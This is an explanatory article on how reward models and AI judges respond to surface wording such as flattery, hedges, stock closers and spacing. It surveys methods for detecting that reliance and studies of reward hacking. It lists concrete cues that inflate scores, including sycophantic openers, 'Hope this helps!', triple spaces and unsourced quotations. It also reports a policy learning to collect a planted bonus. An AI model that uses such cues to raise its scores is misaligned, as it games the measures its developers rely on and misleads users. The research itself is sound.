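# Surface Wording as a Source of Reward Model Exploitation

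## What is a reward model, and what is a lexical cue?

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which its developers intend to be higher for better responses. AI companies use these numbers to train chat assistants, to pick one answer out of several candidates and to compare systems. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to grade or compare responses. Both are scorers that work from text, so an answer's score can depend on its phrasing as well as its content, such as a compliment in the first line or an "I think" in the second. If the phrasing alone raises the score, training a model for high scores can fill its answers with that phrasing without making them more useful.

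### How preference labels become a score

The classic training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard form dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

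Reward models are trained on preference labels. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some early projects let annotators rate how much better it was on an eight-point scale, but even these usually reduced the rating to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response before training. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, since it only had to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record whether the annotator preferred the response for its facts, tone or layout. Many developers now have a language model do the labelling, because human annotation is slow and expensive. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, treats this as a variant of the same pipeline, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

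To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then need a rule that connects numbers to labels. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

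$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%; 2 points higher gives 88%, and 3 points higher gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

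Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. It is about 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction, 0.69 for no gap, and 1.31 for a gap of 1 in the wrong direction, so training pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. The calculation includes no measure of truth or helpfulness. Using any feature of the text that helps predict the label, even a single word, lowers the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, so a reward model is a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

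The formula also rests on assumptions that real preferences often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference in rewards matters, and the choice of annotator makes no difference. For questions of wording, the single-number assumption probably matters most. Correctness and pleasantness add to the same score, so enough pleasantness can make up for an error.

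AI judges skip the fitting step. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, in which the model must compare two answers, explain its reasoning and return a verdict for A, B or a tie. The prompt includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Whether a model follows this instruction has to be tested. Other judges grade one response at a time. Judges may also use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, or accept or reject a response by comparing it with a reference answer.

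### How developers use the score

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model being trained is called the policy. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this step, compares each response with others the policy sampled for the same prompt, so a response is reinforced only if it scores well relative to the others. The annotators take no part in this step, so their preferences affect the policy only through the score.

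Developers commonly reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This slows the policy's movement towards odd text that happens to score well, but the reward model still gives that text high scores.

Best-of-n selection is a simpler use of a reward model. The system samples n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. No weights change, but selection still magnifies small differences. When several candidates are equally good, the user receives the one with phrasing the reward model scores higher.

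### Lexical cues and the test for reliance

A lexical cue is a word or phrase that a writer can add or remove without changing the substance of the answer. The table gives four answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?", with scores invented for the example. Its last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between each answer's score and the plain answer's score.

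| Version | Answer | Invented score | Predicted preference over the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | 2.0 | – |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | 1.2 | 31% |
| Flattering | What a brilliant question! Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | 2.6 | 65% |
| Jargon-filled | At standard atmospheric pressure, H₂O undergoes its liquid–vapour phase transition at 100 °C. | 2.3 | 57% |

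Every version gives the same temperature, yet with these scores best-of-four selection would return the one with the compliment. Repeating this comparison over many questions tests whether the scorer relies on a cue. Two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue are called a counterfactual pair. If the cue shifts the score in a consistent direction across many pairs, the scorer relies on it.

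The definition includes "as far as possible" because rewording an answer usually changes its content a little. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer. One of their sample pairs starts from the statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The technical version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The second term means the breakdown of fat in fat cells, which the plain version doesn't mention. Researchers can tighten such pairs, but pairs that differ only in wording are rare outside of toy examples.

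Even in the toy example, a hedge is harder to classify than a compliment. The hedge in the boiling-water answer makes a settled fact sound uncertain, and a reader might waste a minute checking it, so a small deduction would be defensible.

### When wording should move the score

A reward model can be right to change its score when the wording changes. Scholars do not know when Homer was born, or whether one poet of that name existed, so "Homer was perhaps born around 750 BC" tells the reader about a real uncertainty that "Homer was born around 750 BC" leaves out. A good reward model should rank the hedged sentence higher. In this sentence, "perhaps" is part of the content and so is not a lexical cue, although the same word would be one in an answer about boiling water. Anyone testing how a reward model responds to hedges therefore has to know which claims warrant them.

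Other wording pleases people without improving the answer. Some of the evidence comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where users see two anonymous responses and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that model rankings changed after a statistical correction for length and text formatting. The site's operators later extended the correction to tone in their *sentiment control* analysis, which counts emojis and uses a language model to sort each response into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. These analyses adjust ordinary user votes and don't test controlled rewrites of responses. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) acknowledge that better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone, in which case the correction would remove some of the credit for real quality.

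If people do prefer answers with a cheerful opener, even though it carries no information, whether a reward model should give the opener points depends on what the score is for. A product team that wants to predict which of two answers users will pick would predict badly with a score that ignored cheerfulness. For a developer who wants the score to track whether medical advice is correct, the same points are an error. Lambert defends the first use, arguing that style is tied to how people take in information and that a model that is more fun to use has delivered value. That seems right, but it leaves open whose enjoyment the labels measure, since paid annotators compare two answers side by side, while a user may read "What a brilliant question!" dozens of times a week. Lambert also lists the gap between annotators' judgements and users' wishes among the unresolved problems of RLHF.

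No such defence is available for wording that raises the score when people do not prefer it, because the score then fails both as a forecast of human choice and as a measure of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for this by showing their pairs to human annotators as well as to scorers. The AI judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, and the humans about half the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. The human data are fairly limited, with 100 pairs per feature and three annotators per pair, and a majority of three can be wrong about whether a technical term was needed. Still, the gaps are too wide for that alone to explain them.

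In the same study, the reward models chose sycophantic answers at a rate close to the human one, but the AI judges did not. Any judgment that a cue causes a fault therefore has to name the scorer as well as the cue. The preference for flattery was clearly a fault in the AI judges, while in the reward models it roughly matched human preference, and whether that counts as a fault depends again on the purpose of the score.

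### Reliance and exploitation

Reliance is a property of the reward model, and researchers can measure it on a finished model without using or training a policy. Exploitation occurs when a policy in training produces a cue more and more often because the cue earns reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reward models' dependence on spurious features and the divergence between score and goal that appears under optimization pressure.

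Exploiting an empty cue is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a narrower, formal definition by Skalse and others, under which hacking occurs only if optimizing the score makes true performance strictly worse. Under that definition, a policy that opened every answer with a harmless compliment, and otherwise answered as well as before, would not count as reward hacking. The broader definition suits the study of wording better, because a stock phrase often wastes the reader's time without making the rest of the answer worse.

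A simple equation makes the distinction precise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

and speak of reward hacking when the average bias term rises over the course of training while average true quality stays flat or falls. A scorer relies on a cue if the cue contributes to the bias term at all. A policy exploits the cue if training makes that contribution grow.

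A judge's reliance on a cue does not guarantee that a policy trained against it will learn to exploit that cue. In the same study, Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added a fixed bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against each of these judges, once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus. No hacking emerged in the other two (blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the special format in the health questions), although the bonus was available throughout. The researchers suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

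Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw the same thing in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, with a flaw that nobody had planted. Their judge checked answers to mathematics problems against a reference, and on 63% of the problems it accepted a lone "{" as correct. A policy trained against that judge could therefore have earned reward on most of the problems without solving them. But only five of its 76,800 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 families of worthless answer the researchers were tracking, and it never began to exploit them. Exploitation appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the starting policy to produce such answers occasionally.

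Reliance on a lexical cue can do damage even if no model has ever trained on the score. A leaderboard that ranks systems by an AI judge's verdicts will favour a system whose ordinary style contains the cue, and best-of-n selection will give users the flattering answer out of sixteen.

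## How can you tell that a score depends on wording?

The easiest way to look for reliance on a cue is to count words in data that annotators have already labelled. A slightly better way is to check how well surface features alone predict the labels or scores. Both methods find correlations, which can appear even when the scorer ignores the cue. Editing a response and scoring it again gives causal evidence, as long as the edit changes only the cue. Examining the activity inside a reward model is in principle the most direct method, but so far it has explained only part of what researchers see.

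### Counting words in labelled data

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic with roughly 160,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each labelled with a human preference. A commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) counted two strings in the dataset's training data. "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. So when just one response contains the string, rejecting that response matches the human preference 83% of the time for "https://" and 58% of the time for "I don't know".

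These counts show that a shortcut was available, but not that any reward model used it. The commenter also pointed out that each rule fails on many training pairs, which a model may handle correctly by using other features.

A worse problem with counting is that cues tend to occur together. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) wanted to train a harmless preference into a reward model as a control. They took 1,000 machine-written pairs of sound medical answers and labelled the politer answer in each as preferred. The politer answers were also 29% longer and had 37% more hedges. An exclamation mark appeared in 41% of the politer answers and in none of the others. The politer answers also tended to be vaguer. In a pair about afternoon headaches, the politer answer leaves out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, which the other one names.

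Suppose a scorer gave one point for every 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and nothing else affected the score. It would score these politer answers about a point higher on average, because they are about 30 tokens longer. Anyone who compared scores by wording would wrongly conclude that the scorer rewards thanks, hedges and exclamation marks.

Training on such data can also teach an unintended preference. When Puri and Prakash trained their control model, the correlation between the score gap of two answers and the difference in their hedge counts rose from 0.07 to 0.26. This correlation doesn't establish whether the hedges themselves change the score.

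### Predicting labels from surface features

A surface-feature baseline extends the counting to many features at once. The researcher fits a simple model using only features such as length, hedge count and number of list items, then checks how often it predicts the label correctly. If it does much better than chance, a scorer could do well on the same data without judging quality.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for such features. Its developers ran it on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark with six subsets, and it found the familiar length and formatting patterns without instructions to look for them. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest features did not involve particular words. In another, a length feature had an odds ratio of 2.0, meaning the odds of the label doubled when the feature was present. Layout seems to predict these labels better than vocabulary does.

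In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. The labels may carry no surface signal, or they may carry one that the candidate features can't express, and *UNMASK* acknowledges that the search alone doesn't show which. The search also used the benchmark's labels without a reward model, so its findings describe only the benchmark.

The method is more useful as a precaution. Puri and Prakash needed the reward models in their main experiments to learn from the content of medical and financial advice, so they checked that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths (within 10%) and similar numbers of hedges (within 3%). This keeps the models from relying on length or hedging, although other shortcuts may remain.

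### Changing one cue at a time

Counterfactual pairs give stronger evidence than correlations. The usual measure is the average difference in score between the version with the cue and the version without it:

$$\text{effect of the cue} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R(x_i,\, y_i^{\text{with}}) - R(x_i,\, y_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i^{\text{with}}$ and $y_i^{\text{without}}$ are the two versions of the response, and $R$ is the reward model's score. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect, the quantity a drug trial estimates. An AI judge that only picks a winner gives no score to subtract, so researchers report how often the version with the cue wins, counting a tie as half a win. A win rate of 50% means the judge shows no overall preference.

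*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a test of whether the word "AI" affects a reward model's scores. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without, and a reward model scored both. The responses with "AI" averaged 5.84 and the others 5.23, and the response with "AI" scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. The responses in each pair had similar content, but GPT-4.1-mini wrote them separately instead of editing one into the other, so other differences may account for some of the gap.

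Some researchers look for reversed preferences instead of averages. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that finds the words to which a score is most sensitive, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the reward model prefers the answer it had rejected. This shows that rewording can reverse a preference, but not how often ordinary wording does so. A second test in the same paper appends stock sentences to the answers. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, a reward model first preferred "August 2, 1776" to "July 4, 1776". It switched when the August answer ended with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the July answer ended with "This response is helpful and safe for general users." The paper treats such additions as leaving the meaning unchanged, which is debatable for the warning because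 it gives readers some reason to trust the answer less.

### Why RATE rewrites twice

Editing thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it, but language models also fix unrelated flaws as they edit. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* using a cue that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the rest alone, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began.

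One review started "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great to see some" and corrected the typos without being asked. The rewrite scored −5.6. The typos account for the 2-point difference, but comparing the original with the rewrite makes it look like the effect of starting with a vowel.

RATE's solution is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that started "It was great to see some", and the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore zero, which is correct.

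The algebra is short. Treat a score as the sum of a part $c$ that depends on the cue and a part $s$ that depends on incidental style. For a response that originally has the cue, comparing it with a single rewrite gives

$$(c_{\text{with}} + s_{\text{original}}) - (c_{\text{without}} + s_{\text{rewriter}}) = (c_{\text{with}} - c_{\text{without}}) + (s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{rewriter}})$$

The last bracket is the error. Putting the response through the rewriter a second time gives both versions the rewriter's style, so the error cancels on average and only the effect of the cue remains. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the cue, and if the score is a sum with no interaction between cue and style.

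The sample rewrites in their appendix show the method working and failing. In one, GPT-4o had to make a response more positive. The original asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", and GPT-4o replaced it with a cheerful explanation of the company, which raised the score from 0.077 to 0.108. When asked to reverse the sentiment, GPT-4o kept the explanation, and the score fell to 0.094. With a single rewrite, the estimated effect of positive sentiment would be 0.031, the difference between the original and the first rewrite. The double rewrite lowers the estimate to 0.014 because it compares the two rewritten versions, which both contain the explanation.

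In another sample, the rewrite to negative sentiment changed what a criminal justice degree is *able* to do into what it is *unable* to do, and the second rewrite changed it back. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109, in that order. This time the mistake reverses along with the sentiment, so it can't cancel out, and RATE counts the effect of a false claim about the degree as an effect of tone.

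In the tests where Reber and colleagues knew the true answer, RATE did much better than the alternatives. As they misspelled more words in the reviews that started with a vowel, the single-rewrite and naive estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The naive estimate compares the average score of responses that have a feature with the average of those that don't.

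On several leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE for length, and smaller ones for positive sentiment. Naive comparisons may therefore account for part of what people call length bias, and may have understated the importance of tone. The correction is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

RATE can also separate the effect of adding a cue to responses that lack it from the effect of removing it from responses that have it. These effects can differ substantially. The effect of adding the cue is the relevant one for predicting what a policy would gain by starting to use it.

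### Searching for biases nobody has guessed

Rewriting tests need a hypothesis, and few people would think to test a reward model on the number of spaces between words. In February 2026 Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated this step as well. Their target was Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They wrote 20 topics, including Python debugging, political opinions and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models turn each topic into a set of user prompts. For each topic the search runs as follows:

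1. Six open models of various sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes features that separate high scores from low ones. The researchers reverse the scores they show it, so that it looks for faults, and they don't mention reward models, so that it won't just repeat biases known from the literature.
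3. A rewriter adds each proposed feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
4. The program keeps the candidates that best combine a rise in reward with a low win rate from the judge. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and these go back to step 3.

A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average and the judge picks the edited version less than half the time. After up to five rounds, the researchers retested the remaining features on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies. They removed duplicates and kept only features that people would find undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of these passed a final test on unseen prompts, which required a significant effect on both the reward model's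 scores and the judge's choices with at least two of the three rewriters. The table gives their results, with "Hope this helps!" added for comparison. The three figures in each cell come from rewrites by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Feature added | Prompts | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
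| Short clarifications in brackets | The model's consciousness | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
| Stock opener claiming objective analysis "As an AI" | Political opinions | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
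| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24, +1.05, +0.39 | 22%, 36%, 9% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | +2.07, +1.77, +0.58 | 12%, 33%, 16% |
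| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |
| *Not among the ten:* closing "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% |

Most of the ten add content, such as an invented quotation or advice. Only the stock opener is clearly a lexical cue. The triple spaces are typographic, and the brackets are somewhere in between.

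The search found the triple spaces partly by chance. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, which led to the first proposal, "minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalised those by 0.40 on average. The next variation, repeated words, lowered the reward by 0.76. Extra spacing then raised the reward by 0.91, and the search finally reached triple spaces. On the test prompts, the judge chose the triple-spaced version in only about 2% of comparisons, while the reward model scored it more than a point higher on average. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy call this their most surprising result and don't explain it.

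"Hope this helps!" is the most relevant result for the study of wording, although it failed the test. Adding the phrase to the end of a coding answer raised the reward by about 0.9 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 71% preference over an answer that would otherwise score the same. Of the 17 candidates, this one had the strongest statistical evidence of an effect on reward. It failed because the judge had no preference either way, and the criterion requires the judge to prefer answers without the feature. The procedure is therefore good at finding features that make answers worse, but it misses phrases that raise the reward without affecting quality. To find those phrases, a search would have to keep candidates that raise the reward while the judge's preference stays at 50%.

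### Where the rewriting tests are weak

The objection behind RATE applies to Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's pairs. To save money, they used the original answer as the version without the feature, so each pair compares an original with a single rewrite. They told the rewriting models not to correct mistakes, and they used three models so that the result wouldn't depend on how any one model rewrites.

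The three rewriters often gave different results. For one rejected candidate, long bullet points in TikTok ideas, the reward rose by 6.37 with one rewriter and by 0.27 with another. Two of the ten successful candidates, encouragement to gather evidence and a list of common mistakes, look more doubtful than the other eight for the same reason. For these two, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites both clearly raised the reward and brought the judge's preference rate below 50%. They passed because the two-out-of-three rule applied to the reward model and the judge separately.

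The AI judge is a second weak point because it stands in for people. The researchers argue that any sufficiently capable and aligned judge would work, and they publish sample pairs in which the edited answers mostly look worse. But they ran no study with human raters, and some cases are debatable. One sample takes a bare "I can't help with that" and adds a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional, which some users would find patronising and others kind.

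Judges have biases too. *OffsetBias* (2024) reported that earlier judge models struggled with almost every type of bias in its test set, while reward models did relatively better. *CHARM* (2025) found that judges can favour the output of particular models, which matters when a language model also wrote one half of every pair. This search can't find a preference that the judge and the reward model share. A preference for flattery is an obvious candidate, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did.

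Some biases also hold only for some prompts. When the researchers tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and was positive for 13 topics and negative for 7. The average was only about +0.07, so a test on a broad mixture of prompts could easily have missed the effect. Similarly, Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad set of prompts. A claim that a reward model favours some wording should therefore name the prompts tested.

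Finding nothing is also weak evidence that a score doesn't depend on wording. The search found nothing on 13 topics, but its first step can only propose features that appear in the sampled answers. When the researchers planted a bonus for openers such as "Sure" and "Certainly", the search proposed that feature most reliably on topics where only some answers had such an opener. The search could miss a stock phrase that the six models rarely write, unless a later variation produces it.

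### Looking inside the reward model

Editing text is a clumsy way to isolate a cue. Another way is to use a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and people can rarely name what a single number means. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts such a list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and learns to reconstruct the original list from it. The entries in the longer list are called features, and people can often name what they mean because a feature may be nonzero only for, say, web addresses or apologies.

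Riggs and Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using 32,000 features per layer. They estimated how much each feature affected the reward, then switched off the top 300 one at a time. Switching off a feature that was active on "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features were active on "Thank you. No problem!" and "You're right", and adding these phrases to exchanges about simple facts raised the score.

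Switching off a feature is a causal test that needs no rewriter. When Riggs and Brinkmann switched off the features for "You're right", the inflated score fell, but part of the gain remained, so something else in the model was also responding to the phrase. They examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, and their reward model was weak even for 2024. A commenter asked whether they could have found the same things by reading high-scoring answers and trying a few edits. Riggs replied that the features can show what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete the final full stop, and this reward model responded to punctuation. The method seems more useful as a check on counterfactual pairs than as a replacement for them.

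Later studies of the model's internals face the same confounds. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward texts with 1,000 low-reward ones, but the high-reward texts were also longer, so a feature that is more active on them may only be tracking long or finished answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains separate internal dimensions for length, sycophancy and confidence, because a preferred answer may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. It also adds a term for changes that all the rewrites share, so that they aren't counted under one of the named attributes. This term serves roughly the same purpose inside the model as the second rewrite in RATE.

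Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tried using sparse autoencoders to look for undesirable features that raise the reward. Their first experiments were less successful than the text-based search, but they still think the approach is worth pursuing.

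## Do reward models favour positive words?

A score can add points for positive words whatever the prompt. An early experiment at OpenAI seems to have used such a score by design. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, reports an account of it from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. His team had trained a policy for too long against a reward that measured only how positive the text was. Whatever opening the team supplied, the policy steered the story towards a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

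The account is second-hand, and the team tried only prompts from fiction. It still illustrates the effect of a fixed bonus for positive words, because a wedding scene would earn the same bonus however the story opened. Reward models trained on preference labels learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so they could have learned either a fixed bonus or a preference that depends more on the question.

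### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including words and word fragments in many languages, emoji and pieces of computer code. Nine of the models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, in January 2025. The tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters.

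For that smallest model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, the highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "love" (4.34), "sonder" (4.22), "Wonder" (4.19) and "HOPE" (4.16). "Sonder", coined in 2012, means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Near the bottom were "raping" (−9.63), "Hitler" (−9.56), several slurs, "ransomware" (−9.38) and, oddly, "pathologist" (−9.25). A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, scored "freedom" highest (3.36) and a fragment of programming code lowest (−11.43). The ten lists differ a good deal, but some spelling of "love" is in the top four of each.

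"Love" is a reasonable answer to the question, so its high score is not a fault. When the whole answer is one word, changing the word changes the content, so most of these comparisons don't involve lexical cues. A few do, such as "LOVE" and "love", which give the same answer. GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored them 3.25 and 2.28, which corresponds to a 72% preference for the capitalised version under the Bradley–Terry formula. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, the capitals add only about 0.2 to the score.

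In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. GRM-Gemma2-2B's average score was −5.28 over the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. "LOVE" scored almost ten points above that average, while "raping" scored only a little over four points below it.

Christian and colleagues then compared the scores with two published word lists, one that labels words as positive or negative and one that rates them from −5 to +5. More positive words scored higher, as expected for this question. In eight of the ten models, a step of the same size on the rating scale also changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones. The researchers worry that reward models with this pattern are poor at separating bad text from terrible text. They suggest that the usual instruction to annotators, which asks for the better response and never the worse one,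 may contribute to it.

### The same words after a negative question

The important control question was "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" Positive words did not score well on it, and negative words scored higher. A third version, which asked for the "best" thing, gave nearly the same results as "greatest". The reward models therefore scored words in relation to the question, rather than giving positive words a large fixed bonus. A score for positive sentiment alone, like the one in the wedding story, would still have favoured positive words on the "worst" question.

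The difference in slopes also reversed, but less reliably. With "best", nine of the ten models had a steeper slope among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but only in five of the ten models individually.

These results rule out a large fixed bonus, but a small one could survive underneath the effect of the question. A little algebra helps to look for it. Suppose a word's score is the sum of a fixed part $a$ and a part $f$ for how well it answers the "best" question, and suppose that the second part changes sign when the question asks for the worst. Then

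$$\frac{s_{\text{best}} + s_{\text{worst}}}{2} = \frac{(a + f) + (a - f)}{2} = a$$

Adding a word's two scores cancels the effect of the question, so ranking words by the sum ranks them by the fixed part of their score. Christian and colleagues published this ranking. Many of the highest-ranked words, such as "subjective", "depends", "opinion" and "impossible", are non-committal and could answer either question. The lowest-ranked are mostly names of ethnic and religious groups, sexual terms, slurs and code. Ordinary negative words such as "war" and "cancer" are not among them. The fixed part seems to have more to do with evasiveness and sensitive subjects than with cheerfulness.

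"LOVE" is a possible exception, because it is in the top four of this ranking for all three models with 27 billion parameters. But the assumption behind the algebra probably fails for this word. "Love" is an excellent answer to one question and no worse than thousands of other wrong answers to the other, so its sum would be high even without a bonus. The published scores can't distinguish this effect from a real bonus.

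### Common words and the names of groups

Words that are common in English also tended to score higher. The relation was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common than negative ones, so sentiment could explain some of this. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for sentiment, the relation remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

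The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have encountered often, and suspect that the underlying language model's tendencies affect the score. The evidence seems good for the "worst" question but thin for the "best" one. Part of the drop may be due to a smaller sample, since sentiment lists cover only some of the vocabulary. The researchers point out that if full responses show the same effect, it would push policies towards generic prose.

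The low scores for words that name groups of people are more troubling. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary (−11.31), below "jihadists" (−11.06). Only a fragment of code scored lower. "Blacks" was near the bottom for GRM-Gemma2-2B. A search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. The low score is right for the "worst" question, because naming an ethnic or religious group as the worst thing ever is hateful. But "Jews" is merely a strange answer to the "greatest" question, and there is no good reason to score it below gibberish.

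Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two topics from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The data covered about 7,500 topics and 1.8 million comparisons. "Black people" ranked around 203rd with the volunteers and 6,591st on average with the reward models. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th with the volunteers and 5,913th with the models, and "Technology" ranked about 48th and 634th. The models ranked warm abstractions higher than the volunteers did. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, whereas the volunteers put "Universe" first.

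The volunteers aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the topics, so moderate differences mean little. The gap for "Black people" is too large to dismiss for those reasons. The researchers suspect harmlessness training is responsible, because such terms appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses. Their test doesn't show how many points, if any, a full response loses for mentioning a group.

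### Longer strings

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 65 billion possible answers of just two tokens, which is too many to score. Christian and colleagues instead ran a search algorithm on GRM-Gemma2-2B that starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score.

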